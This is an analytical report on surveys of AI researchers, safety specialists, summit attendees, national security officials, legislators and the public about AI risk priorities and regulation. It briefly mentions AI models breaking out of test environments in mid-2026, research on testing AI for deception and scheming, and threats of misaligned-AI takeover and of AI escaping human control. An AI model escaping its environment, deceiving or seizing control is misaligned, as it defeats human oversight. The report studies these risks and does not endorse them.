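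The average for all the technology companies in the survey was 0.98, about the same as for the US government. Six years later, the Delphi panel held AI developers and governments most responsible. This doesn't show a change of mind, because the panel was a different group answering a different question. The two results are compatible, since someone who trusts neither companies nor governments to manage AI alone has a good reason to want each to keep the other in check.

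The Delphi study's "governance actors" category combines all governments with regulators and standards bodies, although researchers surveyed in 2019 trusted the European Union about twice as much as the US government and five times as much as China's. An expert who gave governance actors a 5 might have been thinking of the European Union, the US government or an international standards committee.

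Researchers surveyed in 2019 also had different priorities. They rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues over the next ten years, again from 0 to 3. Bias in criminal justice (2.59), the safety of self-driving vehicles (2.58) and critical failures of AI systems (2.57) scored highest, though most issues scored almost as high. Competition between the United States and China came last at 1.77, whereas the Delphi panel put competitive dynamics among its most severe risks. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the 2019 researchers may have thought the rivalry was dangerous but doubted that companies and governments could manage it carefully.

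The researchers accepted some responsibility themselves. In the same survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of work that might do harm before publishing it, and 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on weapons that select and fire at targets on their own.

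## Where safety specialists would start

The Delphi panel rated risks and said who should deal with them, but it didn't say which work would help most. Two smaller surveys of safety specialists cover that. In one, researchers rated areas of technical work and put forecasting and testing for dangerous abilities at the top. In the other, people attending a summit on existential risk said where their community should send more money and staff, and they favoured advocacy and policy. Much of the difference comes from the lists of options each group was given.

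### Fifty-three specialists and 105 areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the first survey from 21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) covers "AI reliability and security" research, meaning technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, such as testing a model, changing how developers train it and protecting it from theft. The researchers deliberately left out governance and policy.

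The team drew up a list of 105 areas from recent research and consultations with about 15 experts. It then invited 515 researchers to rate them, starting with those who had written papers it had chosen as examples of work in each area. Only 53 (10%) rated any areas. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy.

Respondents picked which of 20 categories matched their expertise and saw only the areas in those categories. They made 546 assessments, an average of about ten per person but only 5.2 per area.

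### How two ratings become one ranking

For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

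O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Their ratings averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, giving the area a score of 19.7 and ranking it fourth.

Multiplying the two scores favours areas that do fairly well on both questions over those that do very well on only one. Measuring the certainty of a model's answers scored 3.75 for both importance and tractability, while controlling who can access a model scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Both pairs add up to 7.5, but their products are 14.06 and 13.06, so the first area ranked 35th and the second 44th.

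This makes some sense, because money achieves little on an important problem if nobody can make progress on it. But the method treats "agree" (4) as worth twice as much as "disagree" (2), which is hard to justify. And the importance score measures how strongly people agree that an area would help, not how much harm it would prevent. A researcher who is sure that one area could prevent an accident killing 200 people and that another could prevent extinction would give both a 5.

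### The top, the bottom and the missing

O'Brien and colleagues ranked only the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. These are the top five and the bottom three:

| Place | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
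| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why oversized neural networks learn well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Built-in tendencies of training methods | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

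The exact order means little. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, its score would have fallen to 18.4 and its rank to sixth. Nearly half of the 76 areas had five importance ratings or fewer, and only 14 had ten or more. The three kinds of testing in the top five had three or four ratings each, probably from largely the same people. Since different people rated different areas, a high rank could also reflect generous raters.

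The general pattern is more believable than the ranking. Areas that involve testing, detecting or monitoring danger did well across several categories, including some with many ratings. For example, better methods for evaluating AI came 14th, and 14 people rated their importance.

O'Brien and colleagues recruited authors from each area, and these people may have favored their own subjects. The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't check. But the three lowest-rated areas all belong to the theory of deep learning, and the few people who rated them had picked that category as a match for their expertise, so they evidently weren't promoting their own subject, at least as a way to prevent severe harm.

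The 29 unranked areas include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. Too few people rated these areas to rank them, which doesn't show that specialists think they are unimportant. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research were also unranked, although most of the leading researchers Field and colleagues interviewed later in 2025 saw that automation as an urgent risk.

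#### Important, but not for $10 million

Several areas scored well for importance but poorly for tractability. Besides access control, they include protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software that developers buy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this work needs larger, multi-year programmes, and that governments are well placed to fund them.

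That may be right, but respondents rated only one budget and one deadline. Someone who doubted that $10 million would help might have thought that the sum was too small, that the time was too short, that nobody knows how to solve the problem, or that companies already spend so much on it that another $10 million would make no difference. Only the first two are reasons to offer more money.

O'Brien and colleagues also stress that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or more on both questions. This is weaker evidence of optimism than it sounds, because people were rating areas close to their own work and didn't have to say what should lose funding to pay for them.

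### Agreement on testing, disagreement on proof

The specialists agreed most about finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured yet. Sixteen people rated this area, more than rated any other, and it ranked sixth. The published averages and variances imply that all 16 agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress. Fifteen agreed that the work was important, and one was neutral.

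The specialists disagreed most about building AI systems that engineers can verify are safe, for instance with a mathematical proof. Of the 12 who rated the area's importance, seven or eight strongly agreed that it was important, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral. The area ranked 45th, with a middling average of 3.92 that obscures this split. A funder who wanted to back a few ambitious ideas might reasonably prefer this area to one that everybody thought was fairly good.

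Respondents were almost as divided on research into what the individual parts of a neural network do, which ranked 60th. Specialists already disagreed about it before the survey. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked which research would reduce existential risk the most. Six named this kind of reverse engineering, making it the most common answer, but two argued against it. Four favoured testing how models behave from the outside. One interviewee, Ajeya Cotra, thought such tests could provide up to 85% of what was needed, while reverse engineering might provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that could come too late. Testing did better in the later survey, which isn't surprising given the two-year deadline.

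### Where summit attendees would send more money and people

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead or influence work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's event, the organisers surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

These respondents were far more worried than most AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers was 5%, but the question in this survey covered every cause, not just AI, and left respondents to decide what counted as disempowerment. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%, and another didn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence.

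The median respondent gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033. The organisers defined this as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical work.

#### More for preventing human takeovers

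The organisers then asked whether the community working on existential risks should give each of several problems more or fewer resources "on the current margin". They scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

The clearest result was support for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power, perhaps permanently. The mean score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more. Work on making the long-term future better, rather than only preventing catastrophe, scored +0.51.

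Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, scored −0.14. Respondents therefore leaned slightly towards spending less on it, even though many of them see it as a main threat and the group thinks humanity may well lose control of its future. Almost all of this leaning came from respondents who expected general AI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more.

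Respondents could give misaligned AI a low score and still think the risk was large, because the question was about a change from current spending, and misaligned AI already gets much more than human takeover does. The philosopher William MacAskill guesses that the AI safety and effective altruism communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentrations of human power. If they spent $100 million on the first and $5 million on the second, someone who thought misaligned AI deserved three times as much as human takeover would still want to move about $21 million from the first to the second.

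MacAskill made the estimate in a reply to Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, and also reported a separate poll of 16 people at the same summit. MacAskill asked them to rank nine causes by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked concentration of human power through AI first and misaligned AI second, ahead of engineered pandemics and other biological risks. The sample is very small, and those who filled in the form may not be typical even of the summit. Still, the poll shows how misaligned AI can be a high priority even when it ranks near the bottom of a list of things that need more money.

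#### Policy ahead of technical research

The organisers also asked which fields most needed significantly more resources. Respondents could choose up to three from a list of 14. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 who answered, or about nine people. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21% would have chosen it.

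Some respondents explained their choices. One thought a serious but survivable AI disaster might lead governments to act, and wanted the groundwork ready so that they would act well. Another thought national security agencies would deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism anyway, but that an authoritarian takeover was more likely to come from those agencies, so outsiders should concentrate on preventing one. Both were looking for work that nobody else would do, which isn't necessarily the work that matters most.

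Hutchinson suggests broader reasons for the growing interest in concentrated power. AI systems have turned out to understand human goals better than many people feared ten years ago, and more people now work on alignment. Progress has outpaced governments but has been slow enough for ambitious people to notice that controlling advanced AI would be useful. Hutchinson also thinks the US federal government has become less respectful of the separation of powers. One reason to worry more about extinction is that it is certainly permanent, while dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. Hutchinson is unsure whether the arguments or the community's general mood did more to change minds.

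### Talent or money

The organisers report broad agreement at the summit that the main limit on AI safety is now a shortage of talent rather than funding. They based this on memos that attendees wrote for the event. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted most of the summary, and the organisers checked it. Attendees didn't vote on the claim, so it is unclear how many would disagree.

"Talent" here includes experienced people as well as more graduates. One survey respondent wanted people with experience who could start and lead organisations, and who knew others worth hiring. The same respondent thought most AI safety fellowships work as internship programmes for the big AI companies, and considered this useful but not enough.

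The 2025 survey's results were slightly different. Of the 31 respondents who favoured the leading areas of testing and monitoring, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. This answer combines a shortage of money with a shortage of people. A charity that can't find anyone able to run a testing team lacks talent, but one that loses a candidate to an AI company offering three times the salary might have hired them with a larger budget.

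The technical specialists also agreed on average that another $10 million would bring significant progress in most of the leading areas, which suggests there are still people to hire. The memos may reflect the experience of people who already run funded organisations and struggle to fill senior posts. Researchers looking for their first grant could see things differently.

### Did the guest list decide the result?

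When the organisers published the summit results, one reader objected that they had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas and had then recommended memos by prominent members of the community. Several of those memos argued for giving more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, which ranked highest in the results. The critic argued that presenting this as agreement among the leaders of AI safety would amplify existing voices, because the people invited represent perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

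One of the organisers accepted part of this. The event was about existential risk, so its guests took that risk seriously. Some had read the agenda and the memos before answering, and some of the most popular memos emphasised human takeover. But the organisers recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. The organiser thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, and that many had considered these questions long before. The survey was prompted partly by disagreement over how the community spends its resources.

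The reply is plausible but doesn't settle the matter. Votes for a memo could mean that it persuaded people or that they already agreed with it. Comparing early answers with late ones would be a better test, but the organiser admitted to not having the full data. Still, it seems unlikely that a few memos changed the minds of 43 people who think about existential risk for a living. The guest list probably influenced the answers more, and would have done so even if people had read the memos later.

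Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the one the critic described, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of these had decent representation at the summit. Others pointed out that people who expect general AI to be a long way off rarely become AI safety leaders, so the 2033 median is probably early for the same reason that the 25% is high. People who work on AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend. Few people with that expertise rated anything in the 2025 survey either, which is why fairness, ethics and privacy went unranked.

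The critic's complaint about the wording also matters. Some respondents may have wanted every field to grow and chosen "more" for nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. A score of −0.14 is so close to zero that a different mix of these two readings could have changed its sign.

### How much the lists explain

O'Brien and colleagues left policy off the list they gave the technical specialists, so the specialists could not have put it first. The summit attendees had three picks from 14 choices, but a single choice covered all technical safety research, so they could not have put the monitoring of AI agents first. At least four of the other choices involved persuading or dealing with governments and companies, so someone who favoured that approach could easily use all three picks on it.

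A specialist who designs tests of whether AI models can help build biological weapons might give such tests a 5 for both importance and tractability in the 2025 survey. At the summit, the same specialist could choose advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy without having changed his mind, because companies can ignore his results until a law or public pressure makes them respond.

McLean had earlier asked 17 specialists, without giving them a list of options, how the AI safety community might prevent a catastrophe. Eight emphasised technical solutions and seven emphasised regulation. A common proposal was a law requiring safety tests before companies release new models, which would need researchers to design the tests and politicians to pass the law.

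The lists don't explain everything, though. The summit attendees could choose technical research and mostly didn't, which suggests that they saw a greater need for extra resources elsewhere. The results can't be compared on concentrated power. O'Brien and colleagues included technical methods for preventing it among their 105 areas, but too few people rated that area for it to be ranked.

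## National security professionals and other policymakers

Many attendees at the summit on existential risk wanted more work on persuading governments. A survey of 111 national security professionals found that some people in and around the US government are already worried, but respondents split almost evenly on whether to put safety or speed first. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran the survey from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, helped design and analyse it. Funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

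### Who answered

IST recruited people through professional networks and referrals from earlier participants (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people (32%) completed the survey. They received $150 for answering more than 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen of them answered in an interview.

Most respondents (87%) were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Of these, 47% had worked in the Defense Department and 36% in the State Department. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the results for serving and former officials, so the survey can't show whether the two groups think differently.

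Of the participants, 85% also worked on the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs, so they were not typical national security officials. Officials who rarely think about AI had little chance of being invited. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. A sample of any size from the same networks would probably have leaned the same way, although IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan write in the foreword that the sample size was meant to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction".

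### Misuse and loss of control

Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. These four appeared most often in their top three:

| Threat | Share |
|---|---|
| Adversaries misusing AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually handing over decisions to AI | 39% |

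National security professionals put adversaries first, which isn't surprising because their job is to think about adversaries. All respondents also saw the choices in the same order, which may have favored options near the top.

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. 87% of respondents gave at least 10%.

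The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports the median probability of 33% as a share of people, saying that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur". DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* (2026) more accurately describes it as a probability that officials gave. The release's figure may, by coincidence, be close to the share of respondents who thought loss of control more likely than not. That share was between a quarter and a half, since at least a quarter gave a probability of 75% or more and fewer than half can have given one above 50%.

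It is less clear what they were predicting, because the report describes AI operating "outside human control", while the release adds "with no way to regain it". An AI agent that briefly escaped its operators' control would meet only the first description.

Respondents chose from ranges of probability for a catastrophe, which IST defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. According to the release, 40% of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, and according to the report, 26% put it at 10% or more. The most common answer was between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. These answers are much lower than the 33% for loss of control, even though they cover a longer period. Many respondents may think AI could escape human control without killing millions of people, or they may have had fairly minor escapes in mind.

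### How IST arrived at 61%

The release opens with the claim that most national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of US leadership in AI. IST got the figure behind this claim, 61%, by comparing each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe with their answer to a separate question about the highest risk society should tolerate for the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI.

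The answers to the second question varied a lot. The largest group (35%) set the limit below 1%, but 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions, and they divided like this:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
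| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. The release doesn't mention that the figure excludes half the respondents.

The nine people in the middle row may not have thought the risk was too high. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" both times could have estimated the risk at 2% and set a threshold of 4%. Without these nine, the share falls to 45%. Yet the report claims in a heading that "most experts" put the risk above their threshold. It also claims in its discussion that most believe the risk "right now" exceeds it, although respondents were estimating the chance of a catastrophe at any time before 2050.

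The answer ranges may also push the figure up. "Below 1%" was apparently the lowest range available, so people who chose it as their limit could only give an estimate that matched or exceeded that limit.

Even if the 61% figure were perfectly accurate, it would not measure how many want the United States to give up its lead. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% and would accept only 3% counts towards the 61%. But if she expects most of the danger to come from terrorists or Chinese systems, she may think that slowing down American companies would hardly reduce it, and might even make it worse.

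When IST asked respondents about the balance between the speed of AI development and safety, 38% chose "balanced", 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but the gap between safety and speed is only about three people. Only 10% of respondents would give priority to systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

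The comparison shows only that, among experienced officials who were willing to give numerical answers to both questions, a large minority thought AI was more dangerous than its benefits justified. They gave these answers before several incidents in July and August 2026 in which AI models broke out of their test environments.

### What the 93% covers

The release also refers to a "strong consensus" among respondents that mandatory regulation is necessary. The only figure it gives for this is that 93% were in favour of mandatory regulations to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI. That number comes from an optional part of the survey that 42 people answered, most of them cybersecurity experts. They had to choose the most effective way to regulate AI's cyber risks:

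| Approach | Share |
|---|---|
| Federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector | 36% |
| Standards for each sector | 31% |
| Mandatory federal requirements across all sectors | 26% |

The three options total 93%, which the report more carefully calls support for "some form of standard". Only the last option, which about 11 people chose, is explicitly mandatory. The first could well be mandatory too, which would bring the mandatory total to 62%, or about 26 people. Sector standards are often voluntary. The question was also about which approach would work best, so someone who disliked regulation in general could still pick the least bad option.

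There is stronger evidence that the same 42 people want early action, since 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems reach dangerous levels of hacking ability. But a cybersecurity specialist who wants rules for AI in power stations may not want a law on how companies train their models. The survey doesn't show that national security professionals in general agree on mandatory regulation.

In the full sample, the best evidence of support for binding rules concerns weapons. Sixty-one percent said the United States should pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% said it shouldn't. Nearly all respondents (96%) agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

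Another result in the release looks doubtful and may reflect a fault in the questionnaire or the data. More than a third of respondents were "extremely concerned" about the lack of international norms for military AI, but none gave that answer for any other diplomatic risk on the list.

### Whether government can check companies' claims

When asked an open-ended question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, many respondents wrote that the government has too few technical experts of its own and therefore depends on the companies whose products it is supposed to judge. One described "no independent capacity for evaluation". Others complained that there is too little investment in testing and no reliable way to measure what the most advanced models can do.

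Respondents rated testing and evaluation as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risks, with 74% giving it 4 or 5 out of 5. A government that can't run such tests has to rely on the companies' own results, which affects whether it can lead on AI safety. To check a developer's claim that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, for example, officials need their own chemists, computing power and access to the model.

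Respondents did not conclude that companies should take charge instead. Several feared that officials who rely on industry for information will write rules that suit industry, a risk Cybersecurity Dive also highlighted in its coverage of the survey. Some also distrusted companies, arguing that they exaggerate what their systems can do and that the models fail badly in national security work.

It's unclear how common these views were. The researchers mention "many" respondents and "a further cluster" without giving numbers. The open questions were also optional, and the researchers used AI models to help find themes in the answers before reading them all. People who specialise in technology policy may also be especially likely to think the government needs more people like them.

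But answers to the closed questions suggest wider problems with government. Asked about gaps in defences against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Of the 42 who answered the section on nuclear weapons, almost none thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. In a separate survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI and that AI companies are gaining power relative to the public sector, according to Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

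These are reasons to doubt that the US government could lead on AI safety today, but it might be able to later if it chose to hire experts and build laboratories.

### Elected officials and their staff

The evidence on elected officials is thinner and mostly older. The best study covers local government in the United States. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), the non-profit CivicPulse surveyed random samples of elected officials in counties, towns and cities, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. These are the shares who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government":

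| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise of 18 points is about three times the margin of error for the difference. The exact levels are less certain, because people tend to agree with statements shown in isolation. But the officials' expectations of particular effects, such as lost jobs or more surveillance, hardly changed between the waves. They may have wanted regulation because AI had become much more prominent, not because they had learned of new dangers.

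Across both waves, 72% of respondents thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". That wording covers biased hiring software as well as catastrophic failures. Just over half did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

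State legislators have more power over AI companies, but few of them answer surveys. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports on a questionnaire emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices replied, about 2%. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans also placed much more importance than Democrats on listening to private companies about AI policy. These percentages are rough because the sample included only about 40 Democrats.

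More recent surveys are small or poorly documented. Forty members of the 132-seat Ohio General Assembly answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most used AI in their work, but that there was confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides in a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, but does not give the number of aides who answered. The word "reasonable" also makes that option hard to reject. Both polls concern which level of government should make the rules, and a legislator could have a firm view on that without thinking AI safety is urgent.

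In May 2023, YouGov surveyed just over 100 British members of Parliament for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The government planned at the time to leave AI regulation to existing regulators, but only 6% of the MPs thought those regulators had the skills for it, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*.

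### Why officials are hard to survey

Politicians and senior officials are busy, and their staff decide which survey requests reach them. Jacobson and colleagues describe their response rate of about 2% as typical. When an office replies, an aide may have filled in the survey. Answering is also a risk for many officials. A senator's reply could embarrass the party if it leaked, and officials who work on classified programmes may not be free to say what worries them. Promising anonymity helps less in small groups, because a table that breaks down 40 legislators by party and region could identify some of them.

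Surveyors can partly get around this by using personal contacts, payment and interviews, as IST did. At the launch of the results, a speaker from the Forecasting Research Institute said the group had been "very difficult to reach in the past" (Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But recruiting through contacts isn't random, which makes the results less trustworthy than those of the survey of local officials. Random samples are easiest to draw from groups of many thousands of officials, but those officials have the least say over how companies develop AI. No comparable sample exists for members of Congress or the heads of federal agencies.

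## How urgent the public thinks AI safety is

In 2026 polls, most Americans said AI was developing too fast, and in one poll 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, almost nobody mentioned AI.

### Too fast, but not to be stopped

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, and 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, and Fox News found a slightly lower one among registered voters in January.

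| Poll (2026) | What respondents judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI in the US | 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | How fast AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Development of AI in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, yet about the same share chose "too fast". People with no firm view may therefore tend to choose "about right" when they have to choose. The highest share who thought AI was advancing too fast was 71%, in a YouGov (2026) poll of an opt-in panel on 9–11 May.

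By late September, leaders of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, and President Trump had rejected the idea. Public opinion on the pace of AI was still about the same as in February. Either the leaders' warnings changed few minds, or most people open to persuasion already thought AI was moving too fast.

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want the government to act. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) comes closer to measuring what people want done. Its poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although they were optimistic about scientific advances.

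### What people want from government

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes the order in which they came:

| Goal | Extremely or very important | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Small |
| Protecting workers | About 8 in 10 | Small |
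| Minimising environmental harm | Most | Democrats higher |
| Growing the economy | Most | Republicans higher |
| Promoting innovation | About half | Small |
| Competing with countries such as China | Slightly fewer than for innovation | Republicans higher |

Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all six extremely important, and few people would probably say that human control of AI doesn't matter. The gap of about 30 points between human control and innovation is more informative, because both goals sound desirable and respondents didn't have to choose between them.

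Fox News (2026) polled a random sample of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, with a margin of error of ±3 points. Asked how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, 40% said "extremely" and 37% said "very". When made to choose which should take priority in regulation, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation.

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. The Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points.

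Many people who expected AI to be very good for the country still wanted more regulation. Among those who thought its impact would be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The second group was only 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, so its figure is approximate. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases could also want the government to check medical AI systems before hospitals use them.

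Like the AI Impacts question about safety research, Annenberg's question doesn't show how much more people want, because "too little" could mean one more rule or a hundred. Questions that spell out the alternatives give some idea of how far support extends. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Most voters thus chose caution even when the question included a possible drawback.

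Support was lower for strict regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August 2026, 59% of Americans said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. The two surveys used different wording ("careful" and "strict") and different samples, but the gap of about 20 points between them suggests that some people who want caution don't want tough rules.

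### Almost nobody names AI first

Every month, Gallup telephones a random sample of adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It doesn't offer a list. The Gallup (2026) results for 1–19 July, from 1,200 people, include these:

| Problem | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| The government or poor leadership | 28% |
| Immigration | 12% |
| High cost of living or inflation | 11% |
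| The economy in general | 11% |
| Healthcare | 4% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 1% |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | 1% |
| Advancement of computers or technology | Less than 0.5% |

Fewer than six of the 1,200 people gave an answer that Gallup classed as technology, the category where most answers about AI would probably go. Gallup recorded more than one problem for some people, so AI wasn't a common second answer either. Technology was at 1% or less in every month from January to July 2026, before September's public argument over an AI slowdown. Economic problems were still prominent in September, when 31% of people named at least one, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

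Gallup may have put some worries about AI in other categories, since a person who fears losing a job to AI might just say "jobs". But even if everyone whose July answer fell under unemployment or "other" non-economic problems had been thinking of AI, the total would be about 6% at most.

AI ranks much higher as a concern when people react to a list than when they answer an open question. Chapman University regularly surveys what Americans fear. In its 2026 results, people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or not having enough money for the future, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). In Gallup's open question, by contrast, money worries of various kinds came far ahead of technology.

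#### How both results can be true

Voters can rate many issues as very urgent without ranking them. Fox News didn't ask voters in its poll whether AI regulation was more urgent than lower prices, and most of the 77% might well have put prices first.

An issue can also be urgent without being the most important one. A voter may think Congress should pass an AI law this year, before companies release more powerful systems, and still think that inflation does the country more harm.

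Gallup also asks about problems facing the country today, while many worries about AI concern the future. Pew asks people what they expect AI to do over the next 20 years, and Annenberg asks about the next 10. Someone who expects AI to destroy millions of jobs by 2040 has little reason to mention it to Gallup in 2026, even though preventing those losses might require action now.

Finally, people answering an open question say whatever comes to mind, and everyday topics come to mind easily because people pay for groceries every week and hear about the president every day. In the Fox News poll, the interviewers brought up AI regulation themselves, so voters could judge its urgency without having to think of it first.

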